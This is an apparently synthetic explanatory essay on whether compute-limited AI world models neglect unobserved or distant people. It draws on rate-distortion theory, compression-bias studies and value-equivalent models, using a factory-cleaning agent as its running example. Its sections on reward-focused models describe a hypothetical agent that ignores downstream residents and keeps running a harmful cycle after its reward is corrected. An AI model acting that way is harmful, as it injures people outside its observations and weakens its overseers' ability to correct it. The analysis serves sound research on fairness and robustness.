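# Do compute-limited world models systematically discount unobserved and distant people?

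## What the question asks

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how the world will change, with or without the system's own actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use such models to try out actions in simulation before taking them. The world is too big to model completely, so every model leaves some things out and represents others only roughly. The question is whether the people left out or represented roughly are mostly those the system cannot see, or those its actions reach late and indirectly. If so, the system may underestimate their gains and losses when it chooses what to do.

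Suppose an AI agent schedules a factory's cleaning cycles. It chooses when to flush the tanks, how strong the solvent should be and how long to rinse. Its dashboard shows the operators minute by minute. The night staff, who work in any fumes left by a late cycle, appear only in a weekly report. The rinse water runs into a river, and the people downstream who drink from it never appear in the agent's data.

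### World models, partial observability and planning

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as a loop. At time $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which in the factory example includes the solvent in the river and the health of everyone who drinks from it. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ (the dashboard, plus the report once a week) and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Partially observable" means that $o_t$ shows only part of $s_t$.

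The agent has to estimate the rest. Ideally, this estimate is a belief state, $p(s_t \mid h_t)$, which gives a probability for every possible state of the world, given the whole history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far. The agent updates it in two steps. It first runs the old belief forward through its world model to account for its last action, then shifts probability towards the states that fit the new observation. For the operators, both steps happen every minute. For the night staff, the model runs without correction all week, until the report arrives at the end. The agent never gets a report on the residents, so its belief about them depends on the model and whatever it can infer from the dashboard.

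*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans by proposing several sequences of actions, using the world model to predict the states each would lead to, and scoring those states against its goal. It then acts on the best sequence. Many systems carry out only the first action, take in a new observation and plan again. Finding the best plan exactly is out of reach for most real problems. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives the formal result that with a finite horizon the task is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, and that with an infinite horizon no algorithm solves it in general. Working systems therefore approximate the best plan, and they score only what the model predicts. If the model stops tracking the rinse water at the drain, poisoning the river doesn't lower a plan's score.

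The field's own definitions allow a world model to leave things out. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, require a world model to predict the aspects of the environment that matter for the task, not to reconstruct a complete external world. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), defines a world model as a compression of physical processes under finite computing resources. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, go further and recommend "the simplest model that preserves the distinctions relevant to the query". What the model includes then depends heavily on who writes the query. It can leave out the river if the query is "Will the tanks be clean by six?", but might need to include it if the query is "Is this cycle safe?"

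Many agents have no separate component labelled a world model, but the question may apply to them too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partially observable worlds. The caveat that matters for the factory is that the goals in the proof refer to real states of the world. If every goal refers to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the states behind them.

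### Three kinds of compute limit

Some limit is unavoidable. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. Reinforcement learning researchers call this idea the big world hypothesis, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also argues that choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no agent is perfectly rational outside trivial environments. The paper instead proposes bounded optimality, which requires only that an agent behave as well as its computational resources allow, so an agent could meet that standard and still neglect the residents.

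"Compute limit" here means any cap or penalty on a model's size, memory or running time, three quantities that people often confuse.

Capacity is how much information a trained network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training language models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so every correct prediction must come from memory. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes, and any further information must replace what is already stored or share its space.

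Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a model down as briefly as possible. It usually works as a penalty instead of a cap. The standard form, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is a two-part code: choose the model $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the model in bits and the second term is the length of the data $x$ once the model is there to help predict it. An extra detail earns its place if it saves more bits on the data than it costs to state. Description length can be far below the space a network takes up on disk. As Finzi and colleagues note, counting the raw weights can greatly overstate the information in them, above all when a large model has trained on little data.

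Running time is how many steps of computation the model may take before it must answer. A limit on running time can restrict the model even when the description is short. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is only a few lines of code, but on standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer who lacks the key and has only polynomial time can't tell its output from coin flips. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent might have the true laws of physics and the true starting conditions and still work out the consequences only very roughly.

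Developers deliberately limit how long today's language models run, because long chains of written reasoning cost money. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including one that tightens the cap on reasoning length step by step during training. Such limits can reduce accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to reason before they decide, a budget of 512 tokens (word fragments) roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but one measure of accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a length penalty.

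In the factory, each of the three limits would have a different effect. With too little capacity, the model has no room for the river beside the tanks and the shift patterns. Under a description-length penalty, the model keeps a few lines about the river only if they help to predict data the agent receives. With too little running time, the model may include the river in full, but the planner stops simulating before the water gets there.

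### Unobserved people and distant people

An unobserved person is someone whose state does not reach the system's inputs during the period in question. The night staff, for example, are unobserved between reports. An agent may still know something about people it does not observe. If it has learned from ordinary text, it could infer that rinse water ends up in rivers and that towns draw water from rivers, and so hold a fairly good belief about residents it has no data on.

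"Distant" has three senses.

- Causal steps. The solvent goes from tank to drain to river to well to kitchen tap, and the model must predict each stage from its own prediction of the one before.
- Time. Solvent might build up in the riverbed and do its harm ten years later.
- Rarity in the training data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes a frequency cutoff in language models, below which they fail to store a fact. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

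A person can be unobserved or distant without being both. An operator who falls ill in twenty years' time is distant in time, even though the agent watches them every minute. A neighbour who breathes the steam over the fence is one step and a few minutes away, but may not be in any dataset.

### Three meanings of "discount"

"Discount" has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning. Designers usually multiply future rewards by a factor that shrinks with delay. At 0.99 per day, a harm one year away counts for about 2.5% of the same harm today. Designers choose this factor explicitly, and it would apply equally to an agent with a perfect model, so it is separate from any discounting that a compute limit might cause.

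Outside that usage, "discounting people" can refer to three different failures. Omission means the model has no variable for a person or group. A coarse estimate means the variable exists but its value is poor, for example because the model stores one average for a whole town. A lower moral weight means a given gain or loss to someone counts for less in the decision, even when it is known. The first two are easy to tell apart in a factored belief, which *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) describes as a list of variables, each with its own probability distribution. A vague belief about the residents' health would appear in that list as a wide distribution, while an omission would leave no entry for it.

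Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. A fast cleaning cycle saves the factory 10 units compared with a slow one. It costs the operators 1, the night staff 3 and the residents 8. Score each plan as the saving minus the sum of everyone's estimated loss times their weight,

$$\text{score} = \text{saving} - \sum_i w_i \hat{h}_i,$$

and give the slow cycle a score of 0. The agent runs the fast cycle if its score is positive.

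| Agent | Residents' loss as it enters the score | Score of the fast cycle | Score after someone reports the true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, equal weights | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Omission | 0 | +6 | +6, until the model gains a variable for residents |
| Coarse estimate (2 in place of 8) | 2 | +4 | −2 |
| Lower moral weight (one quarter) | 2 | +4 | +4 |

The last two agents behave identically until they receive accurate information. The agent with the coarse estimate then changes its plan, but the agent with the low weight won't unless somebody changes its objective. The first agent shows an as-if discount, meaning that it acts as though the residents mattered a quarter as much because its estimate is poor, not because it values them less.

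A coarse estimate can also be too high. If the agent had estimated the residents' loss at 12, it would have acted as though they mattered one and a half times as much as everyone else.

### The chain

The worry in the title joins four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. A compute limit makes the model coarse, so that it treats different situations as the same.
2. The coarseness falls mainly on unobserved or distant people.
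3. The model then underestimates their stakes, meaning how much the choice between plans changes things for them.
4. The agent's decisions neglect them: it picks plans that it would reject if it had an accurate model.

Any one of these steps could fail while the others hold. The agent might have more memory than it needs. The lost detail might be the third decimal of the tank temperature. The estimate for the residents might be imprecise but too high, or the agent might respond to its uncertainty by choosing the slow cycle or asking someone to test the water.

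"Systematic" also requires the error in the third link to have a predictable direction. Let $e_i = \hat{h}_i - h_i$ be the error in the estimated size of person $i$'s stakes. A systematic discount requires $e_i$ to be negative on average for unobserved or distant people, and proportionally more negative than for people like the operators. An agent that underestimates everybody's losses by a fifth is biased, but it doesn't discount unobserved or distant people relative to others. If $e_i$ averages out to zero over many decisions, the error is noise rather than a discount. The agent then sometimes does too little for the residents and sometimes too much, which can do real damage.

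A fair test also has to compare a compute-limited agent with an unlimited one that has the same inputs and the same goal, so that any difference between them comes from the limit on computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) presents Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality as covering limited information, limited computation and limited time. Partial observability is a shortage of information. An agent with unlimited computing power and the same dashboard would still be unsure about the people downstream, and if its reward covered only tanks and output, it would ignore them however well it could predict their health. Nobody appears to have run the fair test on all four links together. The evidence covers the links separately and comes mostly from work that had other purposes, and the connections between them are often inferred.

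## How a capacity limit divides detail among people

The first two claims in the chain are that a compute limit makes a model coarse, and that the coarseness falls mainly on unobserved or distant people. Rate-distortion theory, which describes the least error attainable with a given number of bits, is the natural starting point when the limit is on capacity. Claude Shannon developed it to study how far engineers could compress a signal, but it applies just as well to a model that has to store information about several groups of people in a small memory.

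### Rate and distortion

Storing a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, in a finite number of bits always loses some precision. The rate is the number of bits used to store each value. The distortion is the average error, usually squared, in the value recovered from those bits. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, list limits on memory, power and communication among the constraints that the theory covers.

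For a quantity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and variance $\sigma^2$, the trade-off has an exact formula, which appears in *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019):

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad D = \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}.$$

$R$ is the rate and $D$ is the mean squared error. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is the error of a model that stores nothing about today's value and always predicts the mean. Each additional bit divides the error by four. With a variance of 16, the error is 16 at zero bits, 4 at one bit and 1 at two. The rate can be a fraction of a bit because it is an average over long runs of values encoded together.

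Now suppose a model has to store several independent Gaussian quantities and keep their total squared error as low as possible. A bit removes three quarters of whatever error is there, so it does most good where the error is largest. The best policy is to spend bits on the most variable quantity until its error has come down to the level of the next one, then on both equally until they reach a third, and so on. Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. The common error level $\theta$ is the "water level", and each quantity gets

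$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right),$$

with $\theta$ set so that the rates add up to the budget. A quantity whose variance is below the water level gets no bits at all, as *Rate-Distortion Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) explains. This is a sharp cut-off, and it comes from doing the job optimally.

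If some errors matter more than others, the model minimises a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i D_i$. The same procedure then works with an effective variance, $w_i\sigma_i^2$, in place of each variance $\sigma_i^2$. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a weighted version of this kind.

### The factory on two bits

Suppose the factory's developers train the model on old records that cover all three groups, including a health survey of the town downstream. A separate number describes each group's welfare. The three numbers are independent and each has a variance of 16, so the groups are equally hard to predict. But the records contain far more about the operators than about anyone else, so the training loss (the error score that training reduces) gives the operators a weight of 1, the night staff 1/4 and the residents 1/16. Multiplying each variance by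 its weight gives effective variances of 16, 4 and 1.

With two bits in all, try a water level that leaves only the operators and night staff above it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{16}{\theta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{4}{\theta} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 2.$$

The residents' effective variance of 1 is below 2, so they do get nothing. Dividing each weighted error by its weight gives the true errors, and the same calculation works for other budgets.

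| Budget | Water level | Bits: operators / night staff / residents | True error: operators / night staff / residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 16 / 16 |
| 2 bits | 2 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 2 / 8 / 16 |
| 3 bits | 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 16 |
| 6 bits | 0.25 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0.25 / 1 / 4 |

The first bit goes entirely to the operators. The residents get nothing until the budget passes three bits. Until then, the model's estimate for them is the same average every day, whichever cleaning cycle the agent is considering. When a group does get bits, its estimate moves on average by only a fraction $1 - D/\sigma^2$ of any real change, according to the formula in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026). On a two-bit budget, that fraction is seven eighths for the operators and a half for the night staff.

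Raising the budget to six bits brings everyone into the model, but the residents' error is still 16 times the operators'.

With equal weights, the same two bits would split evenly, giving each group two thirds of a bit and an error of about 6.35. The total true error would be about 19, compared with 26 under the unequal weights. But the unequal model has the lower weighted error, 5 compared with 8.3 for the even split, and that is the measure it was trained on, so the residents' absence would not register as a fault in training.

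So the capacity limit creates the cut-off, and the loss determines who falls below it. The formula does not include distance. Suppose the residents' welfare had a variance of 256, much higher than everyone else's. Their effective variance would then be 16, the same as the operators'. The operators and the residents would get one bit each, and the night staff, who work inside the building, would get none.

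Distance can still affect detail indirectly, through the weight each group gets in the training loss. Developers usually have less data about people who are far away or out of sight, and an ordinary loss weights a group by how much of the data concerns it. If nothing in the loss depends on the residents, their weight is zero and the model allocates no bits to them, however large its capacity. This weighting is probably the most common way that distance leads to less detail, but a developer can change it without adding memory.

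### Correlated groups, error caps and choices

The example assumed that the three groups' welfare was unrelated. In a real factory it might be related, since the same solvent reaches all of them. If the residents' welfare had a correlation of 0.8 with the operators', the model could use its estimate for the operators to predict the residents' welfare too. On the two-bit budget, the residents' error would fall from 16 to about 7, lower than the night staff's 8, even though the model allocated the residents no bits. A model may therefore represent unobserved people reasonably well if their welfare varies with that of people it tracks closely. The people at risk of being represented poorly are those whose circumstances vary independently.

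Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints*, confirm that exploiting correlations can considerably reduce the storage needed. But they also find that even when two quantities rise and fall together, the errors in their stored versions can be negatively correlated, so that an overestimate of one tends to come with an underestimate of the other.

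Their main subject is capping the error of each component separately instead of limiting the total error. A limit on the total allows a large error for the residents if greater accuracy elsewhere offsets it, but a separate cap on the residents' error rules this out. In the factory, with independent groups, bringing the residents into the model by capping their error at 8 would take 2.5 bits instead of 2, with the operators kept at 2 and the night staff at 8.

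All this concerns what a model stores. An agent could also store plenty about the residents and fail to use it. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, place the bottleneck between an agent's beliefs and its actions. Their agent maximises

$$\text{expected utility} - \lambda \times \text{rate},$$

where the rate is the mutual information between beliefs and actions (how much the choice of action depends on what the agent believes about its surroundings) and $\lambda$ is the price of information. They simulated a choice among three actions with average rewards of −1, 0 and 1, all uncertain. When information was cheap, the agent tried each action about as often as it was likely to be the best. As the price rose, it stopped taking the worst action, then the middle one, and settled on whichever was best on average. At very high prices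 it chose at random. A factory agent in the middle of that range would run whichever cycle is usually best, even on a day when it had good reason to think the river was low and the solvent concentrated.

### Too few categories

The economists Fryer and Jackson reached a similar result without information theory in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (2008). In their model, a decision maker stores past experiences in a fixed number of categories, matches each new case to a category, and predicts from that category's average. The best sorting has the least total variation, meaning the sum of the distances between each experience and its category's average.

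Their main example is an employer who has dealt with 100 workers: 5 black and low-skilled, 5 black and high-skilled, 45 white and low-skilled, and 45 white and high-skilled. The employer has only three categories for these four types, so two of the types have to share a category.

| Pair that shares a category | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Both black types | 5 |
| Both low-skilled types | 9 |
| Both high-skilled types | 9 |
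| Black high-skilled with white low-skilled | 18 |
| Black low-skilled with white high-skilled | 18 |
| Both white types | 45 |

If the black workers share a category, its average skill is halfway between low and high, and each of the 10 workers is half a unit away from it, for a total error of 5. Every other sorting gives a total error of 9 or more. The employer therefore distinguishes white workers by skill and thinks of black workers simply as black. The employer in the model has no ill will and could see everyone's qualifications. The rarer group shares a category because it has few members, so mistakes about them add little to the total error.

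In this example, the employer underrates the 5 high-skilled black workers by half a unit and overrates the 5 low-skilled ones by the same amount. The average error is zero, so the employer's categories are coarse but don't produce a systematic discount. Fryer and Jackson point out, however, that if employers don't recognise skill in black workers, those workers have less reason to invest in it, so fewer may do so and the category's average may fall. A discount can then develop from errors that were balanced at first, but only because the people in the category respond to how others treat them. Residents who don't know the factory's model exists can't respond to it in this way.

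As with the weights in the factory, the result depends on what the decision maker needs to get right. Fryer and Jackson add a second, social kind of encounter, in which race matters and skill doesn't. Sorting by skill beats sorting by race only if the expected stakes of the economic encounters are more than 1.8 times those of the social ones. An employer who cared enough about hiring well would sort people by skill instead of race, using the same number of categories.

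Very rare groups can disappear. In another of their examples, an advertiser can make only three advertisements for 1,010 consumers, only 10 of whom have the less common value of one attribute. The best sorting ignores that attribute, even though the advertiser can observe it. With five advertisements, the best sorting would start to use the attribute. In the terms used for the factory, the 10 consumers go from omission to a coarse estimate as the number of advertisements grows.

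More experience with a group can make its category fit it less well. Fryer and Jackson give an example with four types of people and two categories. When the first type has 70 members, its distance from its category's average is 0.696. Adding 20 more members, with everything else unchanged, changes the best sorting. The first type is now placed with a different group, and its distance rises slightly to 0.712. They also show that multiplying all the experiences by the same number changes nothing, because the categories are still just as scarce.

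For this reason, their general theorem needs strict conditions. It guarantees that a minority is sorted more coarsely only if every minority type is rarer than every majority type, the minority's types are not too unequal in size, and there are nearly as many categories as types (roughly seven for every eight). Outside those conditions, rarer groups are often sorted more coarsely, but this isn't guaranteed.

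### Cut-offs in trained networks

Real networks don't solve these optimisation problems exactly, so experiments are needed to find out whether they divide capacity in the same way. Most experiments so far have been on language models, image compressors and speech recognisers. None of these systems plans with a world model, so applying the results to the factory agent is an inference.

The closest match to the theory is *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), in which Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the researchers tested whether the models could reproduce these facts. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter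 of the data or less, but began to memorize them above 30%.

Training for longer barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. Each unit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the overall loss most, so the biographies get none as long as web text reduces the loss more. This is the same reasoning as in reverse water-filling, with web text in place of the operators.

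Their theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. They tested this on 10,000 biographies of varying frequency and measured an exponent of 1.15. At that rate, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts a little less than half as common. The frequency cutoff that Li found for researchers with few citations fits this pattern.

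One proposed remedy is to delete people from the data. In a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, keeping a random 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining person then appeared more often. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero. A less drastic method, adding short summaries of the same facts, let a model learn 20 times as many facts from real Wikipedia biographies.

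Face compression has an even more literal bit budget, because the networks minimise distortion plus a penalty on the bitrate. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied nine types of neural network that compress photographs of faces into very few bits and then reconstruct them. At low bitrates, the networks lightened the skin in African faces but changed other groups' skin type much less. Human annotators' ability to identify the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%.

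The usual error measures showed almost none of this. Two gave nearly identical curves for every racial group, and a third differed only slightly. The networks were trained to reduce this kind of error, and by that standard quality was about the same for everyone. Equal weights were enough to give the residents in the factory example an equal share, but a loss that treats groups equally can still discard the detail that matters most to one of them if that detail contributes little to the total error.

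Balanced training data was only a partial remedy. One racially balanced dataset reduced the bias at medium bitrates, but another didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Even a network trained only on African faces tended to lighten the darkest ones, possibly because they were a minority within that dataset. Training only on faces with the darkest skin type helped much more. Some of the measured bias came from the classifier used to evaluate the results, since blurring alone made it misclassify more than 30% of African faces.

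### Shrinking a finished network

Developers often train a large network and then shrink it. They may prune it (delete some of its weights or layers), quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits), or distil it (train a smaller network to imitate it). Researchers can then compare the model before and after tightening its capacity limit, which is close to what a fair test of the whole chain would need.

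Pruning a speech recogniser can increase errors much more for one group than for others. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, removed half the weights of Whisper-large-v3, a widely used speech recogniser. The share of words it got wrong rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. Assuming each correction takes five seconds, the gap between the two groups in the time needed to correct errors grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Differences in recording noise did not explain the disparity.

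An average can hide this. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the speech-processing part of a similar system and retrained the connection to its language model each time. Removing the top two layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Removing eight layers widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

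Both groups' error rates nearly doubled, so the ratio between them fell only slightly, from about 2.0 before pruning to 1.9 after. Pruning therefore made the system more unequal if one counts extra mistakes, but not if one counts proportional change. The extra mistakes are probably what matters to someone who has to live with them. The effect on other gaps varied. Pruning widened the gap between men and women, narrowed the gap between age groups, and did not clearly widen the accent gaps in a second dataset.

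It is also uncertain whether rarity is the cause. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that pruning removes weights that serve uncommon kinds of speech, but say their experiments cannot confirm this. In their results, pruning raised the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups by 58% in the largest Whisper model but lowered it by 56% in the smallest, because there it did more damage to the group the model had served best.

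How a model is shrunk also affects which groups lose accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues found that quantizing to 8 bits was nearly harmless to every group. At 4 bits, the smallest model began producing runaway, repetitive transcripts for some West African accents, and the rate of these transcripts for Kanuri speakers rose from 4.5% to 30%. Distillation narrowed the gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons but made recognition worse for everyone. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), which used census records, distillation reduced one measure of unfairness between the sexes from 0.093 to 0.080 but increased it between racial groups from 0.431 to 0.490.

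In text models, too, stable averages can hide uneven effects across groups. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises an experiment on 50 quantized language models in which overall bias scores changed by less than 2%, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%. According to *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), quantization can shift a model's probabilities by similar amounts for all groups and still widen the disparities in the text it writes.

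*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, by Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence against a simple rule that rare things are lost first. They applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to three language models and tested them on facts of varying popularity. The compressed models were still most accurate on popular facts, but in almost every case they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare ones. Under one mild form of pruning, the models lost 19% of the rare facts they had got right before compression, compared with 38% to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

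Wu's result and Gu's are compatible because they concern different stages. Gu and colleagues measured which facts a network learns, and rare facts were clearly less likely to be learned. Wu and colleagues measured what pruning does to facts a network has already learned. The few rare facts that a model learns may be unusually easy ones, such as a nationality that can be predicted from a surname, and such predictions could survive pruning well. If the same holds for world models, most of the harm to rare groups happens during training, and comparing a model before and after compression would miss it.

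## What models built for reward leave out

So far, the factory's training loss has measured how well the model predicted each group's welfare, and this determined which groups the model represented in detail. Some agents instead train their world models only to predict reward accurately, so the models can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect it. If the reward doesn't depend on the residents, such a model can leave them out and still predict reward perfectly, however much memory it has.

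### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a rule that sorts the states of the world into groups and treats all the states in a group as one. Formally, it is a function $\phi$ from the real states $S$ to a smaller set $\bar{S}$, and the agent plans as though only $\phi(s)$ existed. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five standards that a grouping might have to meet. From strictest to loosest, it must preserve:

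- the rewards and the probabilities of moving from group to group
- the value of every action under every policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions)
- the value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

A plan that is optimal in the simplified world is also optimal in the real one under the first four standards, but may not be under the last.

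Their small example shows how much more the looser standards discard. An agent moves around a grid, and each state also has a color and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the color grows with the color's current value. A grouping of states that preserves the value of every action needs the agent's position and the color, but not the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the color too. The loosest standard keeps only one of the two position coordinates, and planning with that grouping leads to a worse policy.

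All five standards refer to the agent's own rewards and actions. The developers may also group states that are merely similar. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) shows that the resulting loss of value has an upper limit, which depends on how different the grouped states are allowed to be.

### Value equivalence

The value $v_\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Programs usually find values by repeating a small calculation called the Bellman update:

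$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right].$$

The update takes any provisional estimate $v$ of how good each state is and returns today's expected reward plus the discounted estimate for tomorrow's state.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two models as value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if they give the same update for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. A follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, needs only the policies. A model $\tilde{m}$ is a proper value-equivalent model if it gives each policy its true value:

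$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Unless those sets are broad enough, neither definition requires the model to predict the next state correctly.

Suppose two states of the factory differ only in the residents' water, which is clean in state A and contains solvent in state B. A fast cycle leaves solvent in the water the next day, and a slow cycle leaves it clean. The reward covers the saving, the operators and the night staff, so in both states, with the numbers used earlier, the fast cycle earns 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 a day and the slow cycle earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 1 every day is worth 10 in total.

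A model that merges A and B into a single state gets all of this exactly right. The table also shows what happens if the developers later add the residents to the reward, subtracting 8 for each day that ends with solvent in the water.

| Plan | Original reward: real world | Original reward: merged model | Residents added: real world | Residents added: merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cycle every day | 60 | 60 | −20 | 60 − 10*p* |
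| Slow cycle every day | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10*p* |

In the real world, the slow cycle is better under the new reward. But the merged model has only one state to attach the new penalty to, so it subtracts the same daily amount, *p*, whichever cycle the agent runs. Whatever *p* is, the fast cycle still scores 60 higher in the model. The reward now includes the residents, but the model cannot predict that one plan harms them more than the other.

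The developers could avoid this problem by applying a penalty of 8 directly to every fast cycle. The agent would then switch to the slow cycle, but only because the developers had worked out the effect on the river themselves. Otherwise, they have to retrain the model on data that show what happens to the water.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of the result. If the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and no policy's value depends on $y$, then a model can give $y$ any behavior without affecting planning. Their example of $y$ is the background of an image. In the factory, $y$ is the water, and the model could represent it as always clean, always full of solvent or changing at random.

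The proof needs values that don't depend on $y$ for any policy in the set, and in the factory this is true partly because the agent can't see the water. If it had a water sensor, it could follow a policy such as "run the fast cycle only when the water is clean", which earns a different amount starting from A than from B. A model that gave that policy its true value would have to distinguish the two states. So a value-equivalent model can more easily leave out a person who is unobserved. But a sensor gives only weak protection, because the best policy for the original reward ignores the water, and a developer who cares only about that policy can still merge the states.

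The compute limit has not yet caused a discount here, since an unlimited agent with the original reward would run the same cycle. The two agents behave differently only after the reward changes. The agent with the full model then switches to the slow cycle at once, while the agent with the merged model keeps running the old one. The limit therefore makes a mistake in the reward harder to correct.

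Limited capacity also gives developers a reason to build value-equivalent models. In their first paper, Grimm and colleagues compared these models with models trained in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as likely as possible. They varied how complex the models could be and tested both kinds in small environments, including a grid of four rooms and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, and their advantage was largest when model complexity was most restricted. A conventional model uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect the reward, which does more harm when capacity is scarce.

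Large systems such as MuZero work in a similar way. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games without being given their rules, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

### The cheapest model within a tolerance

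Exact value equivalence may still take more memory than an agent has. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, deal with this by combining value equivalence with rate-distortion theory. The thing to compress is the agent's set of beliefs about its environment, and the distortion is the error that a simpler environment causes in the Bellman update:

$$d(\mathcal{M}, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = \max_{\pi,\, v,\, s} \left( \mathcal{T}^{\mathcal{M}}_\pi v(s) - \mathcal{T}^{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}_\pi v(s) \right)^2.$$

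The designer chooses a tolerance $D$. The agent then repeats these steps in each episode (one run of fixed length):

1. It begins with a probability for every environment it might be in. In the factory, these would be all the possible ways that tanks, drains and rivers might behave.
2. It works out a rule that replaces each possible environment with a simpler one. The rule must keep as few bits of information about the original as it can while keeping the expected distortion at or below $D$.
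3. It draws one environment at random from its beliefs.
4. It applies the rule to get a simplified version of that environment.
5. It finds the best policy for the simplified version and follows it for the whole episode.
6. It updates its beliefs using what it observed.

An older method, posterior sampling, leaves out steps 2 and 4, so it keeps trying to learn every detail of the environment, no matter how little it affects the reward.

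Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with acting optimally. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K \mathcal{R}(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

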